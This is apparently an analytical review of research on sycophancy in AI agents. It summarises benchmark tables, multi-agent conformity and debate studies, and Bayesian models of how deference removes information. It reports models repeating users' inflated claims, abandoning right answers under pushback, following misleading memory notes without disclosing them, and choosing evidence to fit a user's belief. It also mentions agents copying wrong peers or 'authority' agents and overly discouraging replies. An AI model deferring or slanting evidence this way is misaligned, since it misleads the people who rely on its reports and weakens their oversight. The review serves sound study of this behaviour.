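| Grok 4.6 | xAI | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | +5 | +17 |
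| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | +1 | +19 |

An agent can question a premise without refusing the task. When a user asked for a sign that overstated a health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the inflated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number.

The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores, since it barely changed when the researchers replaced judges or resampled the claims. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of +1 therefore probably averages some deference on one set of messages and some movement against the user on the other. Scores under instruction depend on the judge, as GPT-5.4 mini alone scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone did. Part of the rise under instruction may also come from the kind of text requested,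 since a memo drafted in the user's voice tends to sound as sure as the user.

### Pushback when the agent has documents

The tests so far give the model nothing to consult. In a delegated task, the agent often has files or tool results to weigh against the user's view, which might make it less likely to defer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Finance Agent, a benchmark in which a model calculates answers from figures it has to find in companies' official filings.

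The researchers rejected the agent's answer, then either asked for another attempt or proposed a wrong answer. In a separate version, the agent called a memory tool that returned invented user beliefs and preferences, all pointing away from the right answer. The table shows accuracy in each case.

| Model | No user view | Rejection only | Rejection and wrong answer | Misleading memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
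| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 67% | 69% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 63% | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 44% | 36% | 58% |
| GLM-4.7 | 51% | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% | 38% | 22% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47% | 31% | 27% | 8% |

Access to the filings didn't keep most models from losing accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points when the user proposed a wrong answer, although it could have checked the filings again. GPT-5.2 resisted open disagreement but lost 7 points to the memory notes. Not all of these losses are due to deference, because extra text can distract a model. Neutral context alone cut DeepSeek 3.2's accuracy by 13 points, though it barely affected GPT-5.2 or the two Claude models.

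The influence of notes from memory is also harder for the user to detect. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged it in 2% of cases, and Opus 4.5 never did. A manager who reads the final figure would not know that a stored preference had affected it.

These models date from late 2025. Current models did better in Wang's audit test, where the agents also had documents and resisted the finance chief's unsupported request. But the finance chief made the request openly and had an obvious interest in a lower figure, so we can't infer from this test how the same models would respond to a preference stored in memory.

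### Checkpoints and feedback loops

Agents often work in rounds, with a person reviewing drafts or approving steps. Each review gives the agent another chance to correct a mistake, but also another chance to defer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, argues that such loops make sycophancy worse. The experiment used 200 hotel reviews, half by real guests and half invented, and asked six models to label each "truthful" or "deceptive" in four conditions:

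1. The model gives a single verdict.
2. After the verdict, the user asks, "Are you sure?" and tells the model to reconsider.
3. After the verdict, the user says it is wrong and asserts the opposite.
4. The model lists three reasons for its verdict and three against, then gives a final verdict.

Jittham defines two rates. Let v₁ be the model's first verdict, v₂ its verdict after the follow-up, y the truth and N the number of trials:

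- Capitulation rate = (number of trials with v₂ ≠ v₁) / N
- Sycophantic capitulation rate = (number of trials with v₁ = y and v₂ ≠ y) / N

The sycophantic rate counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and Jittham reports it only for the condition in which the user contradicts the model.

| Model | Accuracy, single verdict | Changed after "Are you sure?" | Changed after contradiction | Right to wrong after contradiction | Accuracy after contradiction |
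|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.5% | 8.5% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 13.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 9.5% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 7.5% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5% | 11.0% | 34.0% | 27.5% | 44.5% |

In these figures, models changed few verdicts when asked to reconsider and several times as many when contradicted, with 13% to 27.5% of trials going from right to wrong after a contradiction. The sycophantic rate is a share of all trials, including those the model got wrong at first, so it makes inaccurate models look less sycophantic because they have fewer right answers to lose. DeepSeek V3 gave up 53% of its right answers and o3 gave up 24%, a wider gap than the one between their sycophantic rates of 27.5% and 18%.

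However, the reported figures are inconsistent. o3 lost 18 points by changing right verdicts to wrong ones and gained 6.5 by changing wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy should have fallen to 62%, not 66.5%. Across the six models, the reported changes imply an average fall of about 13 points, but Jittham reports 6.3. Both figures could be right only if the models' first verdicts were about 7 points more accurate in the contradiction runs than in the single-verdict runs, even though both used the same opening prompt.

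GPT-4.1's reported figures cannot all be correct if its first verdicts were the same in both conditions. It called 7.5% of reviews deceptive at first and 3.5% after contradiction. Every changed verdict must have been "deceptive" either before or after, so at most 11% of verdicts can have changed, but the reported figure is 15.5%.

Jittham's main measure of amplification, the rise in "truth-bias" between the single verdict and a later condition, has a further problem. Truth-bias is the share of reviews that a model labels truthful, and labelling a review truthful isn't the same as agreeing with the user. When the user insists that a review is deceptive, a model that gives in lowers its truth-bias. The paper also gives the average rise under contradiction as 12.8 points, but the figure calculated from its table is about 11.

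The design also can't show that deference builds up over many rounds, because the user contradicts the model only once. Accuracy fell by about 3.5 points even when the model just listed reasons for and against its verdict, with no user opinion to defer to. As Jittham acknowledges, the models are old and the loops contain no tools or real tasks. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting invented reviews, so many of the models' verdicts were probably close to guesses, which are easier to change than a figure taken from a company filing. The experiment is a reason to test feedback loops in real agents, but not a good estimate of how often those agents give in.

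### Do newer models defer less?

Newer models defer less when a user flatly asserts a false answer or asks for confirmation with "right?". GPT-4 followed the user 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%, a drop too large to explain by the details of one test. The evidence is much less encouraging when the user sounds unsure or has already settled on a choice, or when the belief is part of an instruction.

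Newer models also do not always score lower on the instructional Pander Score. Grok's score fell from +84 for Grok 4.1 Fast to +34 for Grok 4.6, but the lowest score of all 18 models is +12, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Claude Fable 5.

Developers' own reports give outsiders little basis for comparing models on sycophancy. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but the summary gives no figure for the improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on model safety and alignment have sections on deceiving users and obeying restrictions, but none named for sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for it anyway, since it promised to do so after the GPT-4o episode. The Pander Score, an outside measure, places Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash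 among the more deferential of the leading models.

Anthropic qualifies its claim of improvement by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Making a model agree less can also make it needlessly discouraging, which most tests of sycophancy would not penalise.

### Why a test needs both right and wrong pushback

A model can get a perfect capitulation score by never changing its answers. Suppose two agents each get 80 of 100 orders right. The first never changes an answer. When the user objects, the second gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones. The first agent does better on a test in which the user objects only to right answers, with a capitulation rate of 0% against 10%.

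In the office, the better choice of agent depends on which orders the manager objects to. If the manager objects to all 20 wrong orders and to 10 right ones, the stubborn agent still ends with 80 right. The flexible agent spoils one right order but corrects 14 wrong ones, so it ends with 93 right. If the manager instead objects to 50 right orders and no wrong ones, the flexible agent ends with 75 right, and the stubborn one is better.

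A useful test therefore reports separately how often the agent drops a right answer after incorrect pushback and how often it drops a wrong answer after correct pushback. A good agent does the first rarely and the second often, and a single total hides this difference. Çelebi and colleagues report that in SycEval, which tests models on mathematics and medicine, models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

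PARROT separates "stubborn error", in which the model stays wrong without following the user, from "self-correction". But the speaker in PARROT always asserts a wrong answer, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 would accept a right one. The Pander Score has a similar limitation, and Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on it. This concern is realistic because Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions more than Sonnet 5 did but was also slower to accept answers from credible sources.

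Jittham's contradictions include both correct and incorrect pushback because, with only two possible labels, the user is right whenever the model was wrong, which was about 40% of the time. On the reported figures, the models gave up 32% of their right verdicts and 15% of their wrong ones. If they had yielded at random, the two rates would have been equal. If they had yielded mainly when unsure, they would probably have given up wrong verdicts more often. The result would be alarming if it held, but it comes from the same columns that don't add up.

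The quality of the user's objection also matters. "Are you sure?" is a reason for an agent to recheck its answer, but not by itself a reason to change it. On FinanceBench, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 87% to 91% after its answers were rejected without explanation, so a second attempt can help even without new evidence. A fair test of the office manager's agent would include a mistaken objection, a correct objection without reasons, and a correct objection with a delivery record attached. The agent should check its work in all three cases and give the most weight to the delivery record.

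## Deference to other agents

An office manager's agent may consult other agents about two suppliers, combine their replies and report a single recommendation. The manager then never sees which agents disagreed. If the other agents are wrong, the manager depends on their own agent to detect the error.

### One agent reporting for several

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A representative agent received a question and five peers' answers with brief arguments, then chose the final answer. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong option, while the rest tried to answer correctly. All six agents used the same model. The table gives the representative's accuracy, in per cent, on 200 social-science questions from MMLU-Pro,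 a test with ten options per question.

| Model | Alone | 0 wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 43.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.0 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
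| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 44.5 | 40.0 |

One or two wrong peers made little difference here, but accuracy dropped once they formed a majority. With five wrong peers, Gemma 3 12B was right only 0.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 10%, so the model must have been copying the peers' answer. The drop can also start earlier. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy at judging whether a request needed an external tool fell from 56% with one wrong peer to 41% with two and 9% with three.

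The representatives did more than count votes. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time even when three of its five peers backed the same wrong option, which a simple vote among them would have picked. Its accuracy rose only about 2 points when its peers were five honest copies of itself, and fell 31 points when all five were wrong.

The representative may have deferred to a unanimous panel partly because its prompts told it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", to integrate their views and not to explain its choice. The figures therefore don't show how often an agent would yield if it were told to solve the problem itself and treat the replies as advice.

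More capable peers were more misleading. With three wrong peers, a Qwen2.5 7B representative scored 29.9% on the whole MMLU-Pro sample when the peers ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on the 14B version. Ko and colleagues suggest that peers from the representative's own model family are especially persuasive, because Qwen2.5 14B often misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did. But Gemma peers misled the Qwen agents about as much on MMLU-Pro, so a shared family doesn't seem to be necessary for this level of persuasiveness.

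Longer arguments also lowered accuracy more, even from a single wrong peer. When the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy further on MMLU-Pro, but not the 7B model's.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. As a check, the researchers made o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, the representative for a set of GPT-4o peers. They tested it only on BBQ, a social-bias test with three options per question. With five wrong peers, o4-mini's accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across four groups of questions, compared with 17% to 52% for GPT-4o. Reasoning helped, but accuracy still dropped with three wrong peers. Current models can still defer to colleagues, as some did in Wang's audit test.

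Agents can adopt a wrong answer because it comes from an agent labelled as an authority. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated clinic in which one agent had already produced the correct treatment plan and another favoured a wrong one. When the researchers labelled the second agent an authority, the two agents meant to audit and summarise the work followed its plan in all ten runs. Without the label, both chose the correct plan every time. The failure was repeatable, but ten runs of one case don't establish how common it is.

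### Debate

In a debate, every agent can revise its answer after reading the others'. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied groups of two or three agents over five rounds. In some debates the agents settled the matter among themselves, and in others a judge, also a language model, picked one of their answers. At any point, a group is in one of four states:

- Positive agreement (PA): all agents give the right answer.
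- Negative agreement (NA): all agents give the same wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement (PD): the agents disagree and at least one is right.
- Negative disagreement (ND): the agents disagree and all are wrong.

The disagreement collapse rate (DCR) is the share of initial positive disagreements that don't end in agreement on the right answer:

DCR = |PD(start) ∩ (NA(end) ∪ ND(end) ∪ PD(end))| / |PD(start)|

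The table gives results for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. "Alone" is the accuracy of the group's best single model, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B. The judge was always Qwen.

| Group | Alone | Debate | DCR | Debate with judge | DCR with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 71.1% | 45.8% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 72.8% | 36.4% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 36.8% |
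| Three Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% | 36.6% | 66.3% | 31.3% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% | 74.2% | 36.8% |

Debate between two agents barely changed accuracy, while debate among three raised it by 2 to 7 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from discussion, because a vote among three agents who never talked might also have raised accuracy.

The collapse rate makes pairs look more deferential than they are. Suppose 100 questions start in positive disagreement, and 40 end in agreement on the right answer, 35 in agreement on a wrong one and 25 in continued disagreement. The collapse rate is 60%, because it counts the 25 continued disagreements as well as the 35 agreements on a wrong answer. Two agents that both keep their answers therefore count as a collapse even though neither deferred, and a pair has no third agent to break the tie. Pairs also start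 at a disadvantage, because if two agents disagree and one is right, the other must be wrong, whereas in a group of three the right answer may already have a majority.

To link collapse to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues measured how often each agent abandoned a right answer during a disagreement (the "negative agreement rate"). GPT-5 mini then scored from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. The two measures correlated strongly (r = 0.90) across debates on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. But the grader's instructions listed switching to another agent's answer without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy, so the two measures partly capture the same behavior.

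The researchers then varied the agents' dispositions with eight prompts, from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that agrees even at the expense of accuracy. The worst groups usually consisted of very agreeable agents, while the best usually mixed the two dispositions. But choosing a good mixture helped only slightly. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without any such prompt. The best of 45 combinations therefore got only about three more questions right than the unprompted pair, which could easily be chance. A pair of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best when both were troublemakers. Overall, the results are stronger evidence against making every agent agreeable than for any particular mixture.

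### Misleading and correcting

Peers can correct an agent that was wrong or mislead one that was right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the two effects in four older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone, then saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

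When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. The first increase was 47 percentage points and the second only 19. The researchers point out that questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might help it solve them.

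The baseline also exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, which protected right answers and helped correct wrong ones. Without subtracting the baseline, the gap is 11 points. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed no such asymmetry. It followed unanimous peers 95.5% of the time when they were wrong and 98.2% of the time when they were right.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a larger experiment on 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered alone and was then told that four peers had unanimously given another answer.

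| Questions | Right answers switched to the peers' wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

On all three tests, right peers corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than wrong peers overturned right ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for five GPT-4o agents that saw each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Agents that started wrong and had at least one right peer adopted the right answer about 33% of the time, while agents that started right adopted a peer's wrong answer about 24% of the time. These rates adjust for how many peers supported each agent's original answer.

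Wrong peers aren't generally more persuasive than right ones. Whether consultation helps depends on how often the peers are right when they contradict the agent. At the rates Hussain and Nielbo report for MMLU, an agent loses more right answers than it gains only if unanimous peers wrongly contradict its right answers more than about two and a half times as often as they rightly contradict its wrong ones. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the threshold is roughly 1.2 or 1.3 times.

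An agent that is willing to accept corrections may still receive few good ones if its peers are similar to it. Hao and colleagues looked at the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone. No peer had the right answer in 49% of these cases, and a majority of peers had it in only 11%.

Agents defer most when they have no way to check an answer. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave up right answers much less often in subjects they knew well (r = −0.92). A model's size had no detectable relation to how much it conformed. On SimpleQA, models gave up 77.5% of right answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8% of those that were people's names. An office manager's agent that can check prices by adding up two quotes should be harder to mislead about price than about last year's late deliveries, unless it also has the delivery records.

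The content of a peer's message mattered more than its confidence. Peers who said they were certain persuaded models less often than peers who only stated an answer. Adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive on MMLU. On the same benchmark, models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers when all four peers were wrong, and 15.3% when one of the four gave the right answer.

Step-by-step reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it increased the share of right answers that models kept by 7.2 points and the share of wrong answers they corrected by 9.6 points. In subjects that depend on recall, it had little effect on either.

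*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that reasoning halved the rate at which 12 open models conformed to seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Labelling peers as members of the model's own group or another group also changed how often it followed them. The majority was always wrong in these tests, so the results don't show whether reasoning also made models reject good corrections.

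### What agreement among agents can mean

Suppose three agents all recommend the first supplier. Some may have preferred the second but deferred when they saw the others' answers. All three may have chosen the first from the start because they had similar training and share the same blind spots. Or they may have really converged, because one agent found records of late deliveries by the second supplier and convinced the others. The manager can't tell from the final answers which of these happened.

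If each agent records an answer before any exchange, the manager can see whether they agreed from the start. If they did, they weren't deferring to each other, but shared training could still explain the agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave agents different evidence and starting positions, then compared the group's final majority answer with the one the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65% to 76% of cases. Agents that agree early may share a mistake, so someone still needs to check their answer against outside evidence.

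If the agents' first answers differ but their final answers agree, two further tests help explain the change. In one, each agent reconsiders without seeing any peer's response. In the other, it sees its peers' answers but not their reasons. Hao and colleagues ran both tests and a full exchange of answers and reasons, starting from the same first answers each time. They used 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases. The table sorts the changed answers by the least information needed to change them.

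| What changed the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

More than a third of the answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone, so a study that counted every change as conformity would greatly overstate conformity. The 960 cases in the second row are the clearest evidence of deference, because the agents kept their answers when they reconsidered alone but switched after seeing only what others had chosen. These cases make up 29% of the answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone. Being persuaded by reasons isn't necessarily an improvement, since the changes in the third row introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

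The exchange didn't improve the group's decision either. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or exchanged answers and reasons, but the exchange used 57% more text. Both results were only slightly better than the 76.2% from a vote on the agents' first answers.

A single recorded answer is also a noisy measure of what an agent would say alone. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same GPQA questions three times under identical conditions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed. Recording several first answers to each question would show which ones were stable. Models also differ in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

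Agreement can spread even among models from different companies. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models, each from a different company, judge whether pieces of code were correct. They first voted without seeing each other's verdicts, then debated for three rounds. Among the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow throughout, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the verdicts that changed in that round, 96.3% moved towards the majority that the model had seen.

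Much of this agreement would probably have appeared without deference. On 280 pieces of code, unanimity rose from 43% to 84% when the models reviewed the code a second time on their own. It reached about 90% when they saw the others' verdicts and 94% when they also saw the reasons. Shu also showed the models random verdicts, and 89.5% of changes followed the random majority. That figure may overstate deference, because the code was labeled "correct" in 82% of the random verdicts and some models may have been shifting toward "correct" anyway.

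Whatever caused the new agreement, it removed a useful warning that the majority might be wrong. In the first vote, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model dissented on any of them. The 291 cases were easier than average because Shu had to drop any case with an unreadable reply, and unreadable replies were more common when the models disagreed. Even so, the result casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' advice to limit debates to two or three rounds, because 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round.

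Some systems use disagreement between agents to decide when a person should take over. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) examines this use in medical question answering, where a split vote can send a case to a doctor. If the agents consult each other before the system counts their votes, they may agree unanimously on a case that should have gone to a doctor.

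## How much a deferential recommendation tells you

When an agent agrees with an office manager about a supplier, the manager has some reason to become more confident. How much depends on how often the agent would have agreed anyway. As Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point out, Bayes' rule says how far a belief should move if one knows the initial confidence and how informative the source is. A small model with two suppliers, one of them better, shows what deference does to the second quantity. It needs three numbers:

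- p is the chance that the manager's initial lean is right. Here p = 0.6.
- q is the chance that the agent's own judgement is right. Here q = 0.85, and the agent's errors are unrelated to the manager's.
- d is the chance that the agent ignores its own judgement and repeats the lean.

If the lean is right, the agent agrees when it defers (probability d) or when it judges for itself and gets it right, (1 − d)q. If the lean is wrong, the agent agrees when it defers or when it makes the same mistake, (1 − d)(1 − q). Bayes' rule then gives

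P(lean right | agreement) = p[d + (1 − d)q] / (p[d + (1 − d)q] + (1 − p)[d + (1 − d)(1 − q)]).

With d = 0 this is 0.51/0.57, or 0.89. With d = 0.5 it is 0.555/0.785, or 0.71.

The agent can disagree only when it doesn't defer, so after disagreement the factor (1 − d) appears in every term and cancels:

P(lean right | disagreement) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q) = 0.09/0.43 = 0.21.

This holds for every d below 1. Deference makes agreement less informative. It makes disagreement rarer, but no less informative when it comes.

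| d | Lean right after agreement | Lean right after disagreement | How often the agent disagrees | How often its recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 21% | 43.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 21% | 32.3% | 78.8% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 21% | 21.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 21% | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 60% | – | 0% | 60.0% |

Information theory measures, in bits, how much a message reduces uncertainty. The recommendation carries 0.38 bits about which supplier is better when d = 0, but only 0.13 bits when d = 0.5, so deferring half the time removes two-thirds of the information. If the agent marked the cases in which it had deferred, the loss would be only half, but the manager can't tell deference from independent agreement.

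Some of these results assume that the manager's and the agent's errors are independent and that the agent defers at random. If both learned about the suppliers from the same misleading article, their errors coincide, and their agreement is weaker evidence even without deference. An agent that defers mainly when it is unsure will contradict the manager only on strong evidence, so its disagreements are right more than 79% of the time. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) follows earlier work by Calvert in making a similar argument about foreign policy, that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

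Disagreement is less informative if the agent contradicts people automatically, as some newer models may do when a user adds "right?". Suppose an agent never defers but automatically opposes the user's lean 30% of the time. When it disagrees, the lean is still right 40% of the time, compared with 21% without the automatic opposition. When it agrees, the lean is right 89% of the time in both cases. Training an agent to disagree more can therefore make its agreement more informative but its disagreement less so.

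### Trusting the agent too much or too little

A manager who doesn't know that the agent defers half the time takes its agreement to mean an 89% chance that the first supplier is the right choice, when the chance is 71%. The mistake affects how carefully the manager checks, but not which supplier the manager picks. Agreement favours the first supplier and disagreement favours the second, whatever the value of d.

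Suppose choosing the wrong supplier costs $1,000, and a thorough $250 check always finds the better one. When the agent agrees, the unaware manager expects to lose $105 on average by skipping the check, and so skips it. The true expected loss is $293, so the check was worth buying.

The opposite error, overestimating deference, also costs money. If the agent never defers but the manager assumes d = 0.5, the manager pays $250 to avoid an expected loss of $105. A manager who dismisses the agent as a flatterer and ignores it does worse still, choosing correctly 60% of the time instead of 85%. Even if the agent defers half the time, ignoring it lowers the manager's accuracy from 72.5% to 60%. That drop comes entirely from ignoring the agent's disagreements, which deference doesn't make less reliable.

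People may also check the answers that need it less. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* considers users who check surprising answers more often, and notes that this can be rational for someone who gets blamed only for errors that depart from the status quo. The habit also makes sense in the example if the agent is independent, because agreements are wrong 11% of the time and disagreements 21%. But once d exceeds about 0.24, agreements are wrong more often than disagreements. At d = 0.5, the manager should buy the check when the agent agrees and skip it when the agent disagrees, because the expected loss in that case is only $209.

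The manager would find it hard to work out d from experience. The agent agrees with the manager 57% of the time if it never defers and 78.5% if it defers half the time. Over 20 decisions, that is about 11 agreements against 16, and chance alone often shifts such counts by two in either direction. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the manager is usually right, since an agent that never defers would agree 78% of the time with a manager who is right 90% of the time. A manager who overestimates their own judgement will therefore see nothing odd in an agent that often defers to them.

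### When several agents agree

Asking more agents helps only if they add judgements of their own. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the vote is right only 70% of the time. The middle row below assumes that each of the four later agents has a 50% chance of copying the first.

| Later agents copy the first | Majority right | Vote unanimous | Right when unanimous |
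|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| Half the time | 73% | 42% | 87% |
| Always | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Copying half the time removes almost four-fifths of the benefit of voting. It also makes unanimous votes more than twice as common and much less reliable, the same pattern Shu found when models debated whether code was correct.

Agents don't have to see each other's answers for this to happen. Suppose the manager reveals the lean to five agents, each with q = 0.85 and d = 0.5, which judge and defer independently. Deference lowers the accuracy of their majority from 97% to 74%, barely better than that of one such agent. When the lean is wrong, each agent gives the right answer only 42.5% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong too.

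A manager who knew that the agents defer could give dissents more weight. In this example, a dissent is much stronger evidence than an agreement, and two dissents among five outweigh the other three votes. If the manager drops the option they were leaning toward whenever at least two agents object, accuracy rises from 74% to 85%. This works only if the agents judge independently. Five copies of one model with the same prompt may defer and err on the same cases, and then five agreements provide little more evidence than one.

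### A slant that users can subtract

Sycophantic advice is almost harmless in some published models and dangerous in others. The models differ mainly in what the user knows and what the agent distorts.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* presents the most reassuring model in an appendix, to explain why sycophantic advice in its experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Two users hold different estimates of a quantity, such as how much the first supplier would save, and the agent has its own noisy estimate, s. The agent balances accuracy against pleasing the user, so it reports s + β to the user who leans high and s − β to the user who leans low, where β is its level of sycophancy.

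The users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄, and correct for it. Each then moves a fraction w of the way from their own estimate to the corrected message. If the gap between their estimates was Δμ at the start, advice changes it by

w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ].

Suppose one manager thinks the first supplier would save $1,000 a year, another thinks it would cost $1,000 more, and w = 0.5. If the agent is as sycophantic as they expect, its advice narrows the gap between their estimates from $2,000 to $1,000, however large β is. If it slants its message to each manager by $300 more than expected, the gap narrows only to $1,300. The advice widens the gap only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeds $1,000. Naive users underestimate the average slant, so they also converge less.

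Unpredictable sycophancy still makes the agent's advice less informative in this model. A sensible user gives the advice a weight of w = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_a² + σ_β²), where σ_u² is the user's initial uncertainty, σ_a² is the noise in the agent's estimate and σ_β² is the variation in its sycophancy, β. The more β varies, the smaller this weight is.

The reassuring result, however, requires that users be able to correct the agent's bias as well as know about it. If an agent adds a known amount to its estimate, the user can subtract it. But if the agent replaces its verdict with the user's, the user can't recover the original verdict. In the yes-or-no model, a manager who knows that d is exactly 0.5 avoids overconfidence but still can't choose correctly more than 72.5% of the time.

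### Evidence chosen to fit

An agent can also defer by choosing which evidence to pass on. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a user who updates beliefs correctly but doesn't know the agent is choosing evidence this way. The user sees some initial data and picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. An honest agent would respond with data from the real world, and over many exchanges the user's belief would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The sycophantic agent instead supplies the kind of data one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true.

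Batista and Griffiths prove that belief in each hypothesis, averaged over users and replies, does not change, so the users as a group learn nothing. But each user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis grows more certain of it.

The supplier example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 60% of a supplier's reviews are favourable if it is the better one and 40% if it isn't, and the agent selects reviews as if the manager's favourite were better. After 50 reviews, typically 30 good and 20 bad, the manager's odds that the favourite is better have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A manager who started out 60% sure is now 99% sure, but the favourite is still the better supplier only 60% of the time. A manager who knew how the agent chose the reviews would ignore them and stay at 60%. This avoids false confidence but doesn't help the manager choose, because the agent selects reviews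 the same way whichever supplier is better.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people three rounds to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot supplied a new sequence after each guess.

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
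|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
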